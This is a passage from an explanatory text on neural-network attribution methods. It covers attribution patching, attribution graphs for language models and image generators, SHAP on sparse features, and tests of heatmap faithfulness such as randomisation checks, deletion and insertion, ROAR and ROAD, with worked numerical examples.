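estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) · ∂f/∂a,

where the gradient comes from the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit. The estimate assumes that the output follows a straight line between the two activations. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, warn that approximations like this can miss nonlinear interactions. The two-lamp network shows how. Let z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ be the sum that enters the ReLU, which is 1 in the dark run and −0.5 in the lit run:

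| Patch | Estimated change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| h from the dark run into the lit run | −1 | −1 |
| z from the dark run into the lit run | 0 | −1 |
| z from the lit run into the dark run | 1.5 | 1 |

The estimate is exact for h because the output depends linearly on it, but it is wrong for z in both runs. In the lit run, the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate misses the whole effect. In the dark run, the gradient is −1, but the ReLU switches off partway through the change, so the estimate is too large in magnitude. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two values of z would fix both errors but would require more passes.

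The estimate should work best when the two runs are similar, because the function is likely to be closer to linear between them. Researchers can check the highest-ranked units by actually patching them. This catches overestimates but misses units that the estimate wrongly put near zero, so it makes sense to patch a random sample of low-ranked units too.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the steps of one computation as features connected by weighted arrows, or edges. Unlike a list of effects, it shows how units work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a graph for a language model.

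They start by using a transcoder to replace the layers that sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. In their version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers, so the graph doesn't have to repeat the same feature at every layer. For an 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

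To make the replacement exact for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for this prompt, the same simplification CP-LRP makes, so that only weighted sums remain between one feature and the next.

Each edge from a source feature s to a target feature t then has the value

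A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effective weight, which adds up all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature. Suppose two features have activations of 2 and 1 and effective weights of 0.4 and −0.3 on the same target. Their edges are 0.8 and −0.3, so together they add 0.5 to the target's input. This is gradient times input applied to features. The values of all the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, because freezing has removed everything nonlinear in between.

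Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the features and edges that most influence the output, and typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

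The last step is to intervene in the original model. Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement model's output matches the original's on this prompt. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and they might respond quite differently to a change.

Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

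### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

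The researchers labelled each group of features by reading texts that activated them. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general ("say a capital"). The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also contains paths that skip the Texas step, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

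To test this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues pushed each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas".
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

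The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that runs through California to Sacramento. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching with a group of features, although they chose the strength of the change instead of copying the activations exactly. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger change.

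The swap is the best evidence for the Texas step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that the direct effects on features in the earlier layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

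### How well graphs predict interventions

A few successful examples can't show how reliable the edges are in general. Mazur and colleagues tested this more systematically on image generators. For each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each in turn from the original model and measured how much the other 29 changed. They then compared these changes with the graph's predictions for all 870 pairs.

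| Model and target of the graph | Graphs | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, image features | 51 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, text features | 35 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1 dev, image features | 80 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.57 |

Ameisen and colleagues had reported an average correlation of 0.72 for a language model in a similar test. Correlations of this size make a graph a useful guide to which features to test, but pairs with similar predicted effects could differ tenfold in their actual effects. The comparison also ignored direction, so it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly separate promotion from suppression. For image features in FLUX.1 schnell, the features in the pruned graph accounted for only 46% of the target's value on average, and error terms accounted for another 30%.

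The three extra features in the stop-sign experiment came from an attribution graph. To test whether the graph was necessary, Mazur and colleagues also tried three features chosen only because they tended to be active together with the red one. These gave the requested colour in 76.7% of images, not significantly fewer than the 82.1% with the graph's features. The graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. On the other two generators, where a vision–language model judged the images, the graph's features also produced the requested colour more often, by 19 and 24 percentage points.

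The conclusions an intervention supports depend on which model the researchers intervene in. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma 3, a model that takes both images and text, and tested them by changing features and by transplanting parts of one graph into another. They ran all of these experiments on a replacement model, a version of Gemma 3 with transcoders in place of the ordinary layers. The results therefore show that the features control the replacement model, but they don't establish how the original Gemma 3 works.

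Connections between features can also help predict which feature will affect the model's answer. Anthropic collected ten groups of features that looked alike, as the two "green" features did, but only one feature in each group changed the answer when suppressed. A language model then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the texts that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features that each feature connects to, though ten groups is a small sample.

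### SHAP values for sparse features

Applying an ordinary attribution method to the sparse features takes less computation. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences from film reviews. They trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the sparse features in layer 7 whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe. Then they raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

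The rank correlation between SHAP values and the size of these effects was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. SHAP did not recover the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither significant. In the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects.

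The SHAP values explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2, so comparing them is not quite a test of SHAP. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word. Averaging the SHAP values over sentences probably also made them match the direction of the effects less well. In a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation, so the positive and negative values nearly cancel over many sentences. The probe's weights matched the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410. SHAP values for single sentences also did better than the averages, but among active features their correlation with the signed effects was only 0.09 to 0.14.

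In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the attribution scores identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. But when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.520, so the scores could not detect missing evidence.

### What the laboratories say in 2026

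The two large laboratories best known for this work have become less ambitious about taking whole networks apart. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and tracing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting intentions that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspecting their activations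 has become more urgent.

Attribution graphs have become easier for others to make. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) released open-source software that trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter language model in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. The software still holds attention patterns fixed when it builds a graph.

Some researchers question whether the replacement is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of units that respond to unrelated things. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, researchers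 could trace a prediction through the network's own units, and the graphs would no longer need a transcoder or its error terms.

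## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the network

Researchers can check an attribution graph by changing a feature inside the network and measuring the effect. Heatmaps over the input need a similar check, because a heatmap can look convincing without reflecting how the network made its prediction. Researchers can change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too, or remove the highlighted parts of the input and check whether the prediction changes.

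### Why looking is not enough

An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data and no network, so its output can't explain a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares this output with heatmaps for the image network Inception v3, and some of the heatmaps look strikingly similar to it. The filter outlines the bird in a photograph of a bird, and a viewer who expects the bird to matter can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

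A heatmap can also look odd and still reflect the network accurately. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left is strong evidence that it isn't an 8, so a faithful heatmap may highlight pixels with no ink. A heatmap that covered the whole digit evenly would look tidier but wouldn't show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

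### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones. They began with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the input, recomputing the heatmap at each step. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. If a heatmap stays the same throughout, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

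The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps and ran both tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by two measures of visual similarity.

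Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. However, on one measure of visual similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

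Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their heatmaps, the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can make the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one look alike. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 1, 1), and their gradients are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) in the trained network and (−0.1, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4) in the random one. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.4) for the random one. A heatmap of the absolute values looks the same for both, even though the nonzero values have opposite signs.

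Even the gradient of an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies one 3 by 3 pixel filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds up the outputs. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs whose filter windows include it are active. In a uniform area this pattern is the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

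### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained and a random network may therefore both produce heatmaps of the digit, so the similarity is weak evidence that the method ignores the network. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, where one centred object often fills the picture.

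To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and the random network. It also passed the test on their other tasks, so they see no reason in these results to prefer the plain gradient. Their evidence, a set of example heatmaps, shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but someone with ordinary photographs still can't count on it to do so. They accept that a useful method must depend on the network, and suspect that the test is too easy to pass.

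Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results from two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored poorly in a test that randomised the weights of three image networks. But in a test that blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph, these methods identified patches that mattered more to the prediction than those chosen by gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

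They trace part of the contradiction to noise. SSIM is low for any two unrelated patterns, so a method that returned pure noise would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the test.

The other part comes from what randomisation leaves in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights in the layers above can make it affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a network and found that areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the smaller activations contribute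 more to a positive sum under random weights is at most about 3%.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised, because much of it bypasses that layer. After one layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap hardly changed, which is the correct result when so much of the signal is preserved.

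Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all but can't rank the methods that pass, and that seems the right way to use it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) applied the test to Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps still had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with the originals after the network had lost its ability to classify, so they mostly reflect the structure of the image.

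### Deletion and insertion

Randomisation tests can't show whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones. The deletion test checks this on the trained network:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by attribution, with the highest first.
2. Record the probability of the class for the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a neutral value and record the probability again.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left, and compute the area under the resulting deletion curve.

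The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking makes the predicted probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Suppose we remove an image in quarters, once in the order given by a heatmap and once in a random order:

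| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Each quarter contributes the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For the heatmap's order, these averages are 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, and the area is a quarter of their sum, 0.30. The area also depends on the network's initial confidence. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies both tests to a model that answers questions about images, therefore rescales its scores so that the original image and a blank one set the ends of the scale. If we rescale the example's probabilities so that the intact image scores 1 and the empty one scores 0, the areas become 0.25 and 0.50.

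The test uses only the order of the attributions. In the two-lamp network, switching off the first lamp and then the second gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0, an area of 0.5. The opposite order gives 1, 1 and 0, an area of 0.75. Any method that ranks the first lamp higher therefore gets the better score. Occlusion (0.5, 0), Integrated Gradients (0.667, 0.333) and the Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) all rank it higher, so they get the same score even though their attributions differ.

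In an early version of the test, Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, covering 15.7% of each image in 100 steps. On three collections of 5,040 photographs, the score fell fastest when they followed LRP's order, followed by deconvolution's and then plain gradients'. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, but they didn't tune it for the test. On one collection, the score fell more slowly with plain gradients than with a random order. The researchers suspect that the network's gradients were less reliable on those photographs, which differed from its training data.

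Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps score better on deletion, while spread-out ones score better on insertion because they restore more of the secondary evidence. RISE, which produces smooth heatmaps, does especially well on insertion. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from any real image.

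### Missing evidence or a damaged image?

As with occlusion and LIME, the probability may fall only because the network can't cope with an image full of holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and tested a ResNet-50:

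| Images and network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs, original network | 76.7% |
| 10% of pixels left, original network | 0.5% |
| 10% of pixels left, network retrained on such images | 63.5% |

The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

This makes unwelcome results easy to dismiss. *SVD-Fusion CAM* proposes a method that scored best on insertion for a set of medical images but did poorly on deletion. The paper attributes the poor result to the unnatural images that deletion creates. That may well be true, but the explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had decided which test to trust before they saw the scores.

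### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch for each setting. Because the new networks were trained on images altered this way, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information.

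"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 variants of gradient-based methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of noisy copies of the image before averaging them, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

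These results are less damaging than they seem, because ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which features matter for a model's accuracy overall, not which ones drove a particular prediction. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that one doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new network learns to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove different fractions of the pixels partly to detect it.

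The shape of the holes can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect heatmap marks the object, so the holes are on the object's side, and the retrained network can infer the answer from their position. ROAR would then give the perfect heatmap a bad score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the positions of the pixels a heatmap had selected, without their colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full images.

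A different bias favours blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any heatmap. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered holes destroy little information. They then blurred real heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a heatmap more informative about it, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

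This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels.

### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues tried to make removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

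They compared ROAD with replacement by a fixed colour, using eight variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. A fair test should rank these similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
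| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed colour, a method's rank in one order did not predict its rank in the other. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, for example, was the best of four variants in one order and the worst in the other. This may be one reason why, as Sarpong and Commey describe, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

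ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changes the rankings once the removed pixels are filled in this way. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Skipping retraining also means that the test once again uses the original network.

However, two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. Song and colleagues found that blurring also improved ROAD scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons. This is unsurprising, since a single missing pixel is easier to restore from its neighbours than a missing object is. ROAD also works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, because it relies on neighbouring values being similar.

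### Planting the answer

Researchers can also design a task in which they already know what the network must use. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added, and both reached 99% accuracy. Heatmaps should highlight the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In their examples, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation did this.

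They also paired photographs from two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Again, both methods highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. The trained network's accuracy was about 77%, so it's less certain that it always relied on the first group's photograph.

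Planting an answer fixes what predicts the label, but the network may use something else as well. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data illustrate this. Each example has 16 features, and only the first four contain the signal z that determines the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10.

Here a is zero for the other twelve features, η is noise that all the features share, scaled for each feature by d, and ε is further noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that carry no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the four with the signal. They take this as evidence that the test without retraining is misleading.

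However, the linear model can use the other twelve features, which contain the shared noise η without the signal, to subtract noise from the first four. Removing them from the original model therefore harms its predictions, and an attribution method that marked them as important would be describing that model correctly. ROAR measures which features contain information about the label, rather than how the model uses that information.

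Planted tasks are most convincing when the network can solve them only by using the planted feature. But they are much simpler than most real tasks, so a method that succeeds on a digit beside a rectangle could still fail on a medical scan.

### A test on breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much these choices matter for a medical network. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from a public competition, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The network was a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

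The study compared seven methods: attention from the last layer, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and three that combine attention weights with class gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). The deletion test removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with black, with white or with the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches, so it needs no replacement value.

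| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Lower areas are better. (The table leaves out GMAR because the paper gives two different figures for it with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.)

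With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. With black patches, the same heatmaps seemed almost worthless, scoring 0.347 against 0.355. The black patches probably disabled the network early on, regardless of their order. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans, and all the black-patch scores are close to one third, the average a three-class network would get if it gave the same output for every scan.

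Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes the patches, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods in every column, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. The biggest change between columns was in how far these two were ahead of a random order.

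A heatmap's appearance was again a poor indicator of how well the method scored. In the malignant example shown, every method that uses class gradients highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores over the whole test set differed considerably.

Their other finding concerns fair comparison. The deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage over attention rollout, whose heatmap is the same for every class. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's heatmaps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. The areas below are for attention masking, where a random order scores 0.512:

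| Method | Separate heatmap per class | One heatmap for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |

Without information about the class, Grad-CAM did worse than both attention methods. Grad-CAM's 0.336 and attention rollout's 0.413 are therefore not directly comparable, because only Grad-CAM's score used class information. A physician who wants to know why the network called a scan malignant still needs the heatmap for that class. The averaging may also have harmed Grad-CAM in ways unrelated to class information, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that it is the best way to make the comparison.

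The study tests one network on one task, with few scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the network's modest accuracy doesn't matter, because a heatmap should reflect whatever the network does, right or wrong. That argument holds for faithfulness, but a more accurate network might rely on other evidence, which could change how the methods rank. Attention masking works only for transformers, and a scan with most of its patches missing may still be unlike anything in the network's training data.

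## Why methods disagree, and what no attribution can tell

A heatmap can only be faithful as the answer to a definite question, and two methods that disagree may both be correct about different questions. In the two-lamp network with the input (1, 0.5), the dial reads 1. The earlier sections derived these attributions for it:

| Method | Attributions | Question it answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
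| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the dial move if one lamp changes very slightly? |
| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | How far does the dial fall if one lamp goes off and the other stays on? |
| Shapley value | (0.75, 0.25) | How much does a lamp add on average if the lamps come on one after the other, in random order? |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.667, 0.333) | How much of the rise is due to each lamp if both brighten together, in proportion? |

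People make mistakes when they use one of these results to answer a different question. For example, occlusion shows that someone who wants to save electricity without moving the dial can switch off the second lamp. If they relied on the lamp's Shapley value of 0.25 instead, they might leave it on.

### How much methods disagree on real models

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Almost all the time, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. Almost none compared the sizes of the attributions, because they knew the methods use different scales.

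The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) on several kinds of data:

- One network predicted the COMPAS risk category of defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants.
- Another network sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same position in both rankings.
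- On ImageNet photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The figure for news articles may overstate the disagreement. If one method puts a new word at the top and moves the others down one place, the two lists share 10 of their 11 words, but no word has the same rank in both. The results for photographs are also hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on whether the features are segments or pixels, but they used different methods for segments than for pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted sum to masked copies, so one would expect them to agree.

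On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution, which explains much of the disagreement. The two rankings of investments in the first section differed for the same reason.

Practitioners don't seem to have a good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, participants saw pairs of them and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

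Deng and colleagues show nine methods producing clearly different heatmaps for one photograph of a bird. They assume that only one attribution can be faithful, and infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful. The lamps are a counterexample to that assumption. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a network. This spares users conflicting explanations, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, since they may all miss the same thing.

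### Different meanings of "local"

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the network around one input by a weighted sum:

g* = argmin_g E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here f is the network, g the weighted sum, x₀ the input and ξ a random change to it. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the changed inputs. The methods differ in which changes they consider and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its gradients:

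| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Added noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Added noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | All features scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
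| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

In the lamp example, suppose we dim both lamps to a fraction α of their brightness. Integrated Gradients' attributions add up to 1, so weighting each one by α predicts a reading of α. The actual reading is min(1.5α, 1). The prediction is correct at α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 2/3 it is too low by a third. The plain gradient predicts that the reading stays at 1, which is correct down to α = 2/3, but the actual reading then falls to 0 at α = 0.

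Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. If no weighted sum matches the network everywhere, then an explanation that is accurate for one set of changes must be inaccurate for some other set. Its largest error is at least the error of the weighted sum that best fits all inputs, which is 0.25 for the dial if each lamp can have any brightness from 0 to 1. The result is unsurprising, since a simple model of a complicated one has to fail somewhere. It doesn't show that the explanation fails on the changes the user cares about.

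In the tests from the previous section, the way the input is altered largely determines which method does best. On a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries, the researchers altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

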